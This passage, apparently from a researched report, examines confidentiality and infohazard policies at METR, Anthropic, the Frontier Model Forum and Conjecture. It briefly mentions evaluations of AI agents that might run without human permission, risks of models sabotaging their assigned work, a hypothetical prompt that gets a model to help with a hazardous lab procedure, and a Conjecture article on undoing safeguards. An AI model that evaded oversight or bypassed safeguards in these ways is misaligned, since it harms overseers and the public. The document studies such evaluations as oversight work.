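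| Orthogonal, 2023 | Findings that could advance capabilities | Unlisted posts for outside readers | Not stated | It named its main agenda publicly; nothing found on withheld work |
| The eight other organisations | No published policy found | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

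## What rules apply when a nonprofit holds an AI company's secrets?

MIRI and Conjecture wrote rules for their own findings, which they were free to release. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test AI companies' models, sometimes before release, so much of the information they have to protect belongs to those companies. An evaluator that reveals a company's information may break a contract and will probably lose access to that company's models. Evaluators also have to decide for themselves how to handle results that could do harm, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

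### Codenames and rehearsed answers

METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, twice as many as Conjecture had. They range from public to siloed within the organisation and cover METR's funding, policy work and relations with companies as well as the models it tests. The tightest rules protect unreleased models. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may know what the model can do, which company made it and when the tests will happen. They give the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use the codename even when both people in a conversation know what it stands for. More staff can see METR's own tests and methods, and METR eventually publishes much of this work.

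Conjecture told its staff to discuss secrets aloud and avoid writing them down. METR instead writes things down and labels them, which suits an organisation that has to produce written reports anyway. The name of every document and chat channel starts with its confidentiality level, and staff can't share a document outside METR without explicitly marking it for external sharing.

METR also gives its staff standard answers to sensitive questions, as one of Conjecture's readers had suggested. New employees practise them in mock interrogations. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them.

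METR's list of easy mistakes includes confirming that METR doesn't have access to something. Suppose a journalist asks an employee whether METR is testing new models from four companies. If the employee truthfully says no about three of them and declines to answer about the fourth, the journalist can infer that METR is testing the fourth company's model. The list also includes revealing information through meeting names on the screens outside conference rooms, and betting on public prediction markets when METR may have inside knowledge.

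METR's staff may comment on AI companies using only public information. They can point out that a company's safety policy lacks a particular component, but outside official publications they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no laboratory has a model close to doing a certain task. Coming from someone who has tested unreleased models, such a statement would almost inevitably reveal something about them. Because of this rule, some of the best-informed outsiders can say little about these companies in conversation, so it matters a great deal who controls METR's official reports.

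### Who has the last word

METR used to have less control over what it published. Its earlier arrangements with companies required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 in this way. When a reader asked about redactions, Lucas Sato of METR said they were details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of them had changed METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public post that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

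METR negotiated better terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its early 2026 pilot study, which examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their reasoning in full. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to comments.

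The companies still had a lot of power over the result because any of them could leave the study before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not tell anyone. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part.

| Arrangement | Who decides METR's conclusions | Who decides which private facts appear | What METR tells readers about removals |
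|---|---|---|---|
| Certain earlier reports | METR, but the company must approve the report | The company | Varies; for GPT-5, a staff member listed them when asked |
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | METR | Each company | Only those it considers highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Anthropic assessment, published November 2026 | METR | Anthropic | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether the findings depended on it |

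### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how the newest terms work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

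Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more than it had expected.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment, but it couldn't stop METR from disclosing that it had made redactions or from saying whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted information. METR put a notice about the redactions at the top of the assessment. They covered most of its most useful evidence. A table further down lists the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Listing it was difficult because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed sensitive information.

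Readers could see some internal evidence, such as informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their work. But Brinsa reports that METR considered these polls very loose evidence. People's impressions of their own speed are also a poor measure of how fast the company's models improve. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

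The access did bring out facts that were awkward for Anthropic. In a public document in August, the company had said that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version of the document gave a central estimate only slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

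METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, sixteen weeks later.

### "Could accelerate other AI developers"

Anthropic made the redactions because, like Conjecture, it feared that a leak would help someone build more powerful AI sooner. That fear is believable here, since a study of how AI speeds up research could show a rival which uses of AI save the most time and are worth concentrating on. Conjecture had likewise told its staff not to reveal which published techniques it used.

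But Conjecture thought that faster progress was dangerous whoever made it. Anthropic, in its explanation, mentions only *other* developers, though METR had just found that Anthropic itself was speeding up. Anthropic's redactions make the public safer if its rivals are less careful than it is, but they protect its lead either way. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

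Conjecture's policy also explicitly excluded information that was only bad for its reputation. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, so it didn't have to show that a passage was dangerous.

### Three tiers for biology tests

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by AI companies, has proposed a more systematic way to decide what to publish about tests of whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information from each test by whether it should go to the general public, to trusted networks, or only to the few people who need it to prevent harm.

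Suppose a tester finds a prompt that makes a model correct the mistakes in a hazardous laboratory procedure. The public report could state the research question, describe the type of test, give a sample question with the name of the virus removed, and rate the overall risk. Government agencies, other AI developers and trusted researchers could see the detailed method and usually the full account of how an attacker might use the model. The prompt would go only to people who could act on it, such as the model's developer. The tester could share it more widely once the developer had fixed the problem, or after a set period (the Forum gives 12 months as an example).

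The Forum's trusted networks correspond roughly to Conjecture's private level, and its narrowest tier to Conjecture's secret level. However, Conjecture named each person who could know a secret, while the Forum describes them by role. Both schemes are also cautious by default, and the Forum recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard.

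The Conjecture and Forum policies differ more in what they classify. Conjecture preferred to give a whole project one level, so that its staff had less to remember. The Forum splits a single evaluation across all three tiers, which lets far more of it reach the public. Splitting is practical for a report, because an editor can check each passage once before publication, but it would be hard to follow in months of conversation. The Forum also suggests a time limit on secrecy, which is a clear improvement on Conjecture's rules, which set none. It doesn't specify who makes the decision when the tester and the company disagree.

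Many of its recommendations depend on the result of the test. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum wanted more openness when a company uses a test to argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the argument. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it would give the public more evidence for reassuring results than for alarming ones.

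The Forum's guidance is also inconsistent about whether to name a publicly available model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. In one place the Forum recommends naming any publicly available model, so that outside security experts can help. In another it advises against publishing which model was tested if the model has such a weakness.

### Redacting what embarrasses

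The main objection to all these arrangements is that a company may remove a passage because it is embarrassing and call it hazardous. The public can't check without seeing the passage. The Forum's tiers don't prevent this, because they combine safety with business interests. Training data, for example, stays private partly because it could be misused and partly because it is proprietary.

One safeguard is to let the evaluator read the full text and publish an opinion on each redaction. METR did this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned the risk of AI models undermining the work people gave them, and found the redactions justified on balance. In a later review of a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and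 one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the public safety redaction also protected the company's operational security. METR thought publishing the five passages would have somewhat disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although it had a reservation about part of one.

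This is some evidence against the objection, because Anthropic mostly gave business reasons and didn't claim that the material was dangerous. But the safeguard covers only text that a company writes and then removes. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research had no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it hadn't reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

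METR was nevertheless free to criticise the report. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

A second safeguard is financial independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), which announced that METR was getting access similar to an employee's, says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies mainly on donations and can't accept them from employees of leading AI companies.

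Operational independence is harder, because METR can't study a company's internal models without the company's permission. METR acknowledged that this affected its pilot study. To keep good working relationships, it offered companies the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Companies removed some interesting supporting details, and METR didn't tell readers about those removals. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably less true of Anthropic now that it has publicly promised stronger outside assessment, because ending METR's access would attract attention.

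Even a fully independent evaluator would not solve a problem that Cotra (2026) identified in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. An accountant can audit a company's books in private because other accountants would apply the same rules. But much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and METR and the company's own researchers were both uncertain how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently.

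A company could show the evidence to a few more people without publishing it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic in November for the full assessment. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

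Byrne (2026) replied the same day, saying this reasoning added to his concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His committee isn't going to train a rival model, so Anthropic's argument applies only if someone leaks the document. By Conjecture's method, if fifteen MPs and staff read it and each has a 99% chance of keeping it secret, the chance of a leak is about one in seven.

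## Was Conjecture's policy followed in practice?

Conjecture invited scrutiny of whether it followed its infohazard policy when it wrote, "shame on us if we break this principle." An evaluator such as METR can sometimes read what a company has kept secret and tell the public whether the company's reasons were good, but nobody outside Conjecture had that role. The available evidence is therefore limited to the policy's text, the research the company published and a few remarks by its founders.

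### Four promises an outsider could check

Conjecture promised to discuss the policy with all its staff every quarter. Employees would talk about what had gone well and badly, and the company would resolve contradictions and add rules where safety required them. The policy was published on 29 July 2022, so the first review was due by the end of October. A reader commented under the post to ask for a follow-up in six months, while noting that an update might itself leak something. No follow-up appears in Conjecture's list of its articles or in LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, an index of forum posts about the company. This is weak evidence that the reviews didn't happen, because Conjecture had promised to hold them but not to report on them.

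The company also planned to write better guidelines for its secret-by-default rule after trying it for some months. Neither public version of the policy contains them. Conjecture may have written some for internal use, as Roman Leventov suspected.

All four candidates for outside reviewer had already given Conjecture feedback on the policy, so they probably knew roughly what the job involved. Conjecture promised to add reviewers' names once they confirmed, and asked readers to suggest others. Neither version lists anyone as confirmed. Conjecture broke this promise only if someone agreed and it omitted their name. If all four declined or never answered, Conjecture kept the promise but had no outside reviewers for its releases.

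The last of the four promises was to make restricted information public only if a strong majority of these reviewers approved. The summaries in Conjecture's list of articles mention no votes. But a project that started as public never needed the reviewers' approval, and Conjecture didn't publish its projects' starting levels, so an article with no sign of outside approval may still comply with the policy.

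The closest thing to evidence that Conjecture followed its policy is an acknowledgement in a November 2022 post. Conjecture's interpretability team summarised its discussions with researchers at Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, and thanked several of them, including Chris Olah, for comments on the post. This shows that some outsiders saw Conjecture's work before the public did, but not that they helped decide whether to release it.

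### Two versions of the policy

The shorter copy of the policy on Conjecture's website has the same date as the forum post, July 2022. It is evidently an edited version, because one clause refers to a list of "Trusted Sources" above it, but the page has no such list. The forum post names the four candidates at that point.

| Subject | Forum post | Website copy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | Four candidates, and a request for more suggestions | No names, but a reference to the missing list |
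| Secret by default | The rule, with a promise to write better guidelines | The same rule without the promise |
| Who succeeds the coordinator | Connor, Gabe, Sid, Adam, in both places | Job titles in one place, the four first names in another |
| Example of a group that may know private information | Conjecture and Redwood | Conjecture, or unnamed groups in the alignment community |
| Where staff may not publish private information | LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or a paper | Forums or a paper |

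Most of these changes look like tidying. The request for suggestions was a note to forum readers and would be odd on a permanent web page. Job titles stay correct when people leave. The new chain runs from the chief executive to two other senior officers and then the research leads, but whoever changed it missed the second place it appears. If one of the four people changed jobs, the two clauses could give different successors for the coordinator.

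Conjecture might have deleted the promise because it had given up on the guidelines, because it had finished the work internally, or because the sentence made the page look provisional. The deletion alone doesn't show which. Because the two versions carry the same date, the changes could have been made days or years after the forum post. Conjecture also kept the longer version in its list of articles.

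Conjecture said it might ask the trusted sources for help deciding whether someone had leaked a secret on purpose. Because the list of these sources is missing from the website copy, an employee who relied on that copy couldn't find out who they were.

### The founders' assessment after eight months

On 23 November 2022, nearly four months after the policy came out, the founders and a colleague published a frank review of the company's work so far, *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that most of Conjecture's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. They had spent months on a single post about simulators, which experienced researchers didn't find helpful. They had also spent a few months making their research easier for funders to understand, which slowed the research down.

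Conjecture was much briefer about its infohazard policy. It wrote that the policy was binding on all employees and that many people and organisations had supported it verbally. It knew of one other organisation that had privately established a similar policy, but of none that had publicly committed to one. It did not report whether the policy had prevented a leak, delayed a project or needed changes.

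The founders' silence is only weak evidence that the policy was working reasonably well, even though they were so open about other mistakes. A failure of the policy would be harder to write about than a disappointing research project, because describing a leak could draw attention to the leaked information. Even candid founders would therefore have had reason to leave it out.

Leahy and colleagues also admitted that they had polished their work for too long, partly for fear of embarrassing themselves. They promised to publish faster, including work that was imperfect or "sometimes even stupid", while keeping infohazards in their silos.

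Conjecture published faster after the retrospective. Its list has five articles from the nearly four months between the policy and the retrospective, and 17 from the three months after the retrospective. If all 17 had needed outside approval, the reviewers would have had to vote more than once a week. Ben Pace had expected outside review to be slow, so most of these projects probably started as public and never went to the reviewers.

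The 17 articles also give some idea of how Conjecture applied its rule on new projects. About half were technical posts on how neural networks work. One, from February 2023, described how the internal parts of language models change during training. This knowledge could conceivably help someone train a model faster, so someone reading the rule strictly would have kept the project secret.

More plausibly, somebody judged the risk to be small and treated the work as ordinary research, as Conjecture's advice to staff allowed. The company seems to have followed this advice rather than the literal rule, which made the policy looser in practice than its wording. That was sensible, because the literal rule would have delayed publication of most of its interpretability research.

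In the comments under Leahy and colleagues' retrospective, Pace recalled that when Conjecture's staff visited his offices, he had mainly recommended that they publish their ideas so that he and others could evaluate them. He was glad that they had done a good deal of this and thought they could do more.

### What Conjecture published

The company's best-known research from this period was about understanding models. In September 2022 it published work on the "polytope lens". Researchers had often tried to explain a network one neuron at a time, but a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Conjecture's team instead looked at polytopes, regions within which the network behaves like a simple linear function, and found that they mixed unrelated things less than neurons did. Leahy and colleagues later described the practical value of the work so far as negligible.

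In December came an interim report on sparse autoencoders. Results from Anthropic had suggested that networks store their features, the things they recognise, in overlapping form, which makes it hard to tell one from another. To see whether the features could be separated again, Conjecture's researchers chose some features themselves and generated artificial network activity from them. They then trained a small second network, the autoencoder, to reproduce this activity. In outline, it learned to minimise

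‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|hᵢ|,

where *x* is the original activity, *x̂* is the autoencoder's copy, the *hᵢ* are the activity levels of its internal units, and *α* sets how much the second term counts. The first term penalises a poor copy. The second pushes most of the internal units towards zero, so that the autoencoder has to describe each example with only a few of them. The researchers had expected to need something more complicated, but this simple method recovered the features they had put in.

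None of this work obviously helped companies build more powerful AI. The autoencoder result came from toy data, and the simulators post offered a way of thinking about language models but no method for training them. The published articles are equally consistent with a critic's claim that Conjecture had only harmless work to publish and a defender's claim that the policy kept riskier work private.

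Conjecture published much less after February 2023. Its list of articles has six more for that year, though LessWrong dates one of them to July 2022. Growing secrecy could explain the drop, but so could the company's change of research direction, after which many of its interpretability researchers left.

One of the later articles, from a summer research programme, shows how narrow the policy was. It described an efficient way to undo the safeguards in language models. Such information might well do harm if it spreads, but Conjecture's policy covered only findings that could speed up progress towards AGI, so it gave no clear reason to withhold the article.

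### Cognitive emulation

Outsiders cannot list what Conjecture withheld, because they never hear about secret projects if staff follow the rules. The best-known example is one the company announced without giving details.

On 25 February 2023 Conjecture presented cognitive emulation as its new main safety proposal. The aim was to build systems whose limits people could predict, which Conjecture considered far simpler than building an AGI aligned with human goals. It described the announcement as a signpost for this new direction. LessWrong's index lists two sets of questions about the proposal and one response to it, all posted by outsiders in March and April.

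In June, critics of Conjecture wrote that the proposal was hard to evaluate because the company was withholding details under its infohazard policy. Readers had asked for a concrete research path and the strategic assumptions behind it, but had received no answer. The critics suggested that if the details really were dangerous, Conjecture could show them to a small group of trusted researchers. The policy already allowed this, but it isn't publicly known whether the company did so.

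Conjecture's leaders replied that they had already been unusually open. In August 2022 they had discussed their strategy with about 15 grant advisers and with the team of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund. They considered this a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organisation had been through. The discussions can't have covered much of cognitive emulation, though, because Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture: 2 Years*, dated the first rough ideas for it to the late summer of 2022.

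Conjecture may also have left out details because it didn't yet have a concrete research path when readers asked for one in March 2023. Leahy wrote that the plan was only starting to become clear in late 2022 and early 2023, that many technical questions were still open, and that it took another year of work before the company was sure of its direction. Under an infohazard policy, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding its plan or doesn't yet have much of one.

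The dates also show that the November 2022 retrospective left out the ideas that became the company's main project three months later. Leahy and colleagues wrote there that they wanted to make as many of their efforts public as possible, and that they were drafting a post on an updated agenda that combined interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and research tools. They may have been keeping the omitted ideas secret, or they may have thought them too vague to include.

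By February 2024 Leahy was willing to explain more. Conjecture would break a mental task into basic steps, build a combination of language model and ordinary software that could do each step reliably, and then put the steps together. It would use new methods of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), artificial training data and software built around the model. If a user told the system to do ten simple tasks in order, it would do so every time. Leahy thought businesses wanted to buy this kind of AI, and Conjecture was already working on it with its first business customers.

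In 2024, Leahy was publicly advertising an approach to reliability and the demand for it. This is in tension with his 2022 warning that more reliable models would help every company selling AI, and with Conjecture's rule against revealing an interest in certain published methods.

Leahy probably didn't breach the policy. He gave no technical details, the policy's examples all concern faster training, and Conjecture may have classed the general outline as public from the beginning.

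### Leaks and dismissals

We found no reports of a leaked infohazard, or of anyone being fired under the policy, in Conjecture's published accounts or its critics' writing. Leahy said in 2024 that the company had "fired great people", but he gave no reasons, and the firings may have been unrelated to the policy.

The lack of reports isn't surprising. The company might never learn of an accidental leak, and it would have good reason to keep quiet about one it did discover. It had promised to be open about a suspected leak only with the people who already knew the secret.

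Conjecture once accused outsiders of leaking its information, though the information wasn't an infohazard. In June 2023 its leaders wrote that most of an article by two anonymous critics came from confidential discussions held in August 2022. They thought that either somebody had passed the information to the critics or one of the critics had taken part in the discussions. The critics answered that more than 90% of the article rested on public information and their own views, but they removed a reference to Conjecture's original research priorities and some figures on the company's growth plans.

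Even if Conjecture was right, this was outside the infohazard policy, but it bears on how well the policy could have worked between organisations. Conjecture relied on the threat of a ruined reputation, which works only if people can find out who leaked a secret. In this case, Conjecture suspected a group of more than 15 people and couldn't publicly identify anyone.

### Followed, broken or impossible to know

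Conjecture did not clearly break any of its policy's rules, but it clearly followed only a few, and the evidence for most of those is its own statements.

| Rule or promise | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bind all employees to the policy | Followed, by the company's account | The founders' statement in November 2022 |
| Keep infohazards out of faster publishing | Partly followed; the rest cannot be known | It withheld details of cognitive emulation, but outsiders can't tell what else it had |
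| Start any conceivably dangerous project as secret | Probably not followed literally | Frequent publication of technical work |
| Review the policy every quarter | Cannot be known | No published report, and no promise of one |
| Write better guidelines after a trial | Cannot be known | None in either public version |
| Name outside reviewers who confirm | Cannot be known | No confirmed names |
| Release restricted work only with the reviewers' approval | Cannot be known | No published votes or starting levels |
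| Dismiss anyone who leaks on purpose | Never publicly tested | No known case |

Conjecture could have disclosed several of the facts in the "cannot be known" group at little risk. It could have announced that a quarterly review had taken place, or that two of the four candidates had agreed to serve, without revealing anything about its research. Other facts were harder to share, such as the number of secret projects. That number would have shown how much the company used the policy, but Conjecture didn't want even most of its own staff to know it.

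The founders' main accounts of the company's progress, from 2022 and 2024, don't describe any decision made under the policy, so other organisations could learn from the rules but not from Conjecture's experience of using them. An invented or heavily disguised example would have helped show how the rules worked, and Conjecture had written several such examples for the policy itself.

### What happened to the company

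Conjecture gradually became more of a product company. In November 2022 it was building a product team and setting up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, for its products. It promised not to build models beyond the state of the art for these products. By February 2024 it had 20 people and was looking for more business customers. The newest articles listed on Conjecture's website are from December 2024. Two explain how to build simple games and web apps with a product called Tactics, and the third sets out a plan for what the company called cognitive software.

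In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a collection of points from Leahy's public statements, says this followed a change of product direction. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* confirms that he is now US executive director of ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI, but doesn't say when he left Conjecture. Conjecture's website describes a dedicated team working on language models and cognitive emulation, though this description may be out of date.

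Leahy's new job is mostly public. ControlAI says its US operation, which he leads, has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. As Conjecture's infohazard coordinator, he had access to all of its secret and private projects, and he still had that knowledge when he left.

The published policy has no rule for what happens to secrets when the company closes, or for who must then keep or destroy the access documents. The nondisclosure agreements may still bind former employees, depending on their terms and on who now holds the company's rights, but the company can no longer threaten them with immediate dismissal.

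Releasing old work has become harder. The project members who would have to agree may now work for different employers, and it isn't clear who the coordinator is or whether there were ever any reviewers.

Some of that work might be worth reading. Leahy wrote that Conjecture spent many months on dead ends before settling on cognitive emulation, and an account of them could be useful for the same reason as an account of MIRI's failed project. Publishing such work is probably less dangerous now, because large AI developers have had several years to find whatever training tricks a company of about 20 people knew in 2022 or 2023. But under the published rules, a failed experiment that began as a secret project in 2022 would still be secret unless its members had gone through the whole process to release it.

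## What does secrecy cost the research and the people doing it?

When a group keeps a failed experiment secret, another group may spend months repeating it. The harm from secrecy is hard to measure, because nobody can count the work people would have done with results they never saw. The fullest account by someone who has worked under infohazard rules is Beren Millidge's August 2023 essay. He wrote that he joined the alignment community fairly convinced that dangerous ideas should stay secret, but that seeing the rules in practice had turned him against them except in rare cases.

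The essay is one person's testimony. Millidge described failures he had seen in organisations and in the social scene around them, but gave no names, dates or counts. He had worked at Conjecture, but the essay doesn't mention the company, so it isn't evidence about Conjecture in particular. He warned that leaders can abuse such rules, but otherwise assumed that people meant well and that the failures came from ordinary social habits.

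### Ideas that nobody tests

Millidge mainly complained that secrecy cuts ideas off from criticism. A researcher who thinks she has found a faster way to train networks tells nobody, so nobody can point out an obvious mistake. She probably doesn't test the idea either. A rigorous test takes a lot of fiddly work, which many alignment researchers can't or don't want to do, and her colleagues may disapprove because it would be capabilities research. She never learns whether the idea works, and continues to believe it is dangerous.

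A researcher who thinks an idea is too dangerous to pursue may not check whether it is new, because a long literature search looks like a waste of time. Millidge wrote that people had often told him about ideas they considered "super infohazardous". When they later explained the ideas, he recognised them as ones that had been in print for several years, with very mixed evidence that they worked.

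Skipping these checks also makes dangerous ideas seem more common than they are. Suppose the researcher has 20 ideas for faster training in a year, of which 15 are already published, four don't work, and one is dangerous. If she doesn't check, she counts all 20 as dangerous and concludes that people come up with a dangerous idea every two or three weeks, which makes strict secrecy seem more necessary than it is.

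However, Millidge saw only the ideas that people were willing to show him. People are probably more willing to reveal a secret once they have started to doubt its importance, so the secrets he never saw may have been more original. His experience suggests that false alarms are common, but we can't tell from it what share of all secrets are false alarms.

Some of these problems are also easy to fix without publishing anything. A researcher can read other people's papers without telling anyone about her own idea, and an organisation could require a literature search before it makes a project secret. Conjecture's list of what a project leader and the coordinator should discuss at the start of a project didn't include whether someone had already published the idea. Conjecture did suggest setting up a secret project to find out how dangerous an idea was, which would at least test the idea.

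Trusted readers could supply the missing criticism. Conjecture's rules allowed people from outside the company to join a secret project, so a team could ask an expert for an opinion. Millidge expected any such group of insiders to be overwhelmed with requests, but that depends on how many researchers they serve. Suppose four readers share the work, each researcher produces one idea a month that needs review, and each review takes one reader half a day. Each reader would spend just under four days a month on reviews for a company of 30 researchers, and would need more than 37 days a month for a field of 300.

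He also doubted that most of the insights a young field needs would come from people it already trusts. Einstein was working in a Swiss patent office when he made his early discoveries. If physicists had circulated their theories only among professors at a few elite universities, he couldn't have built on them. A panel of trusted readers can catch errors in the ideas it receives, but it can't help a talented outsider who doesn't know those ideas exist.

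### Claims that nobody can check

Someone who claims to have an idea too dangerous to share appears clever and responsible. Other people can't disprove the claim without seeing the idea, and the claimant loses nothing if it is wrong. Millidge compared this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced asset, so the price stays too high. He also imagined a party of socialist intellectuals who all claim to have ideas for billion-dollar companies but say they are too principled to build them. A sensible guest would doubt these claims, though some might be true.

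Experiments suggest that labeling information secret is enough to make it seem better. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) studied how people judge information about American foreign policy. Participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. They also rated a National Security Council document more highly when the researchers presented it as secret, and thought better of other people's decisions when those were based on secret information.

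Governments sometimes know things the public doesn't, so participants may have been applying a reasonable rule of thumb. The rule is less reliable in AI safety, because under a policy like Conjecture's, a project can become secret before anyone has tested it. Members of a secret team may then rate a result more highly than if they had read it in a conference paper.

Conjecture foresaw part of this problem and told its staff that access to a secret was not a sign of status, but this may not change how people feel. Slepian and colleagues found that keeping a secret for an employer made people feel higher in status than keeping one for a friend, a coworker or their family. Employees seem to take the organisation's trust as a sign of their own importance, and a company can hardly share secrets with them without showing that trust.

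An organisation could discourage exaggeration by tracking how accurate people's warnings turn out to be. Whoever asks for secrecy would write down how much they expect the finding to speed up training and how soon others are likely to publish it. When someone else publishes the idea, or a test shows it doesn't work, the organisation could compare the result with the prediction. After 20 or 30 such cases, it would know whose warnings to take seriously. None of the published policies includes anything like this.

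### What silos do to colleagues

Researchers often find a mistake while explaining a problem to someone else, even if the listener says very little. Silos prevent many of these conversations, and Millidge thought they also isolated people and led to distracting contests for status. He added that refusing to share an idea with a colleague in effect tells her she can't be trusted. In his view, an alignment organisation should trust its employees by default, since otherwise it shouldn't have hired them.

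Conjecture's leak calculation shows why a company can limit who knows a secret without suspecting anyone in particular. If each of 30 employees is 99% reliable, all of them deserve trust, but there is about a one in four chance that somebody leaks.

Employees may still feel distrusted, but a clear explanation can help. According to a Columbia Business School article about Slepian's work, employees are far more likely to give leaders the benefit of the doubt when leaders make clear what they can share and why they can't share the rest. Conjecture's staff could read the reasons for secrecy in the company's policy.

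Conjecture also argued that written rules make secrets easier to keep. Without rules, people often lose goodwill by refusing to answer questions and have to work out how to handle each new secret. With them, an engineer can point to the policy instead of seeming to judge the person asking. The experience of Kwa's team at MIRI supports this, since it had looser rules and would have needed a long conversation to work out which ideas it could share.

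But rules that make secrecy easier will probably also make it more common, especially if the coordinator accepts requests by default. The team avoids some awkwardness, while colleagues outside the silo still don't get the result and have no say in the decision.

Secrecy appears to put little strain on employees on average. Slepian and colleagues analysed a survey of 8,419 US federal employees, about a third of whom had jobs that required secrecy for national security or had recently been asked to sign a nondisclosure agreement. On a five-point scale, this group reported about 0.06 points more stress than other employees of the same agencies, and found their work about 0.13 points more meaningful. When the researchers adjusted for rank, length of service and other characteristics, the difference in stress stayed about the same, but the difference in meaning fell to 0.07 points. They found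 no consistent difference in job satisfaction.

These averages probably understate the strain at a company like Conjecture, whose staff socialised mainly with one another and talked mostly about work. Socialising at work might help. In the survey, employees with secrets reported less stress if they were more socially active at work, while there was no such link among employees without secrets. The result is exploratory and doesn't show cause and effect, since people under less stress may socialise more. But it fits Conjecture's suggestion that nobody should work only on secret projects.

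### Waiting for an answer

Secrecy also delays research when a team has to ask permission before it can get help. Ben Pace proposed his deadlines for Conjecture's coordinator because he thought that someone with great power over a project who isn't in constant contact with it will slow everything down by default.

Under his two-day limit for adding someone to a secret project, a team that asked for three new members one after another would wait at most six days, whereas he feared a busy coordinator could delay a project by two months. Most of that delay would come from the team putting off its requests, so it wouldn't appear in any record of response times.

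Pace also worried about Leahy, who as coordinator would be the only person to know every secret. Pace had found it very hard to make strategic decisions without anyone to discuss them with, and suggested that two people should know everything. For a silo of five plus Leahy, each 95% reliable, adding a second such person lowers the chance of keeping a secret from roughly 74% to 70% by Conjecture's method. That added risk seems acceptable if the company's main decisions depend on how its secret projects fit together.

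These were predictions from an experienced manager who had only read the rules. No public record shows how quickly Leahy answered requests.

### A small field and a large one

Millidge was most concerned about secrecy's effect on alignment research as a whole. He thought that secrecy encourages people to imagine a lone genius solving the problem, whereas most sciences advance because many people build on one another's results. His example was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current AI boom. He argued that if only people who were already experts in 2012 had been allowed to learn about later advances, most of the people who have since contributed would never have entered the field.

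The fewer people who see a result, the less likely it is to reach someone who can build on it. If one researcher in 50 has the right background to take a particular result further, the chance that at least one such person sees it is about 10% in a silo of five, 45% in a trusted group of 30 and more than 99% in a field of 300. Sharing within a trusted group therefore recovers some of what is lost to secrecy, but much of the loss remains.

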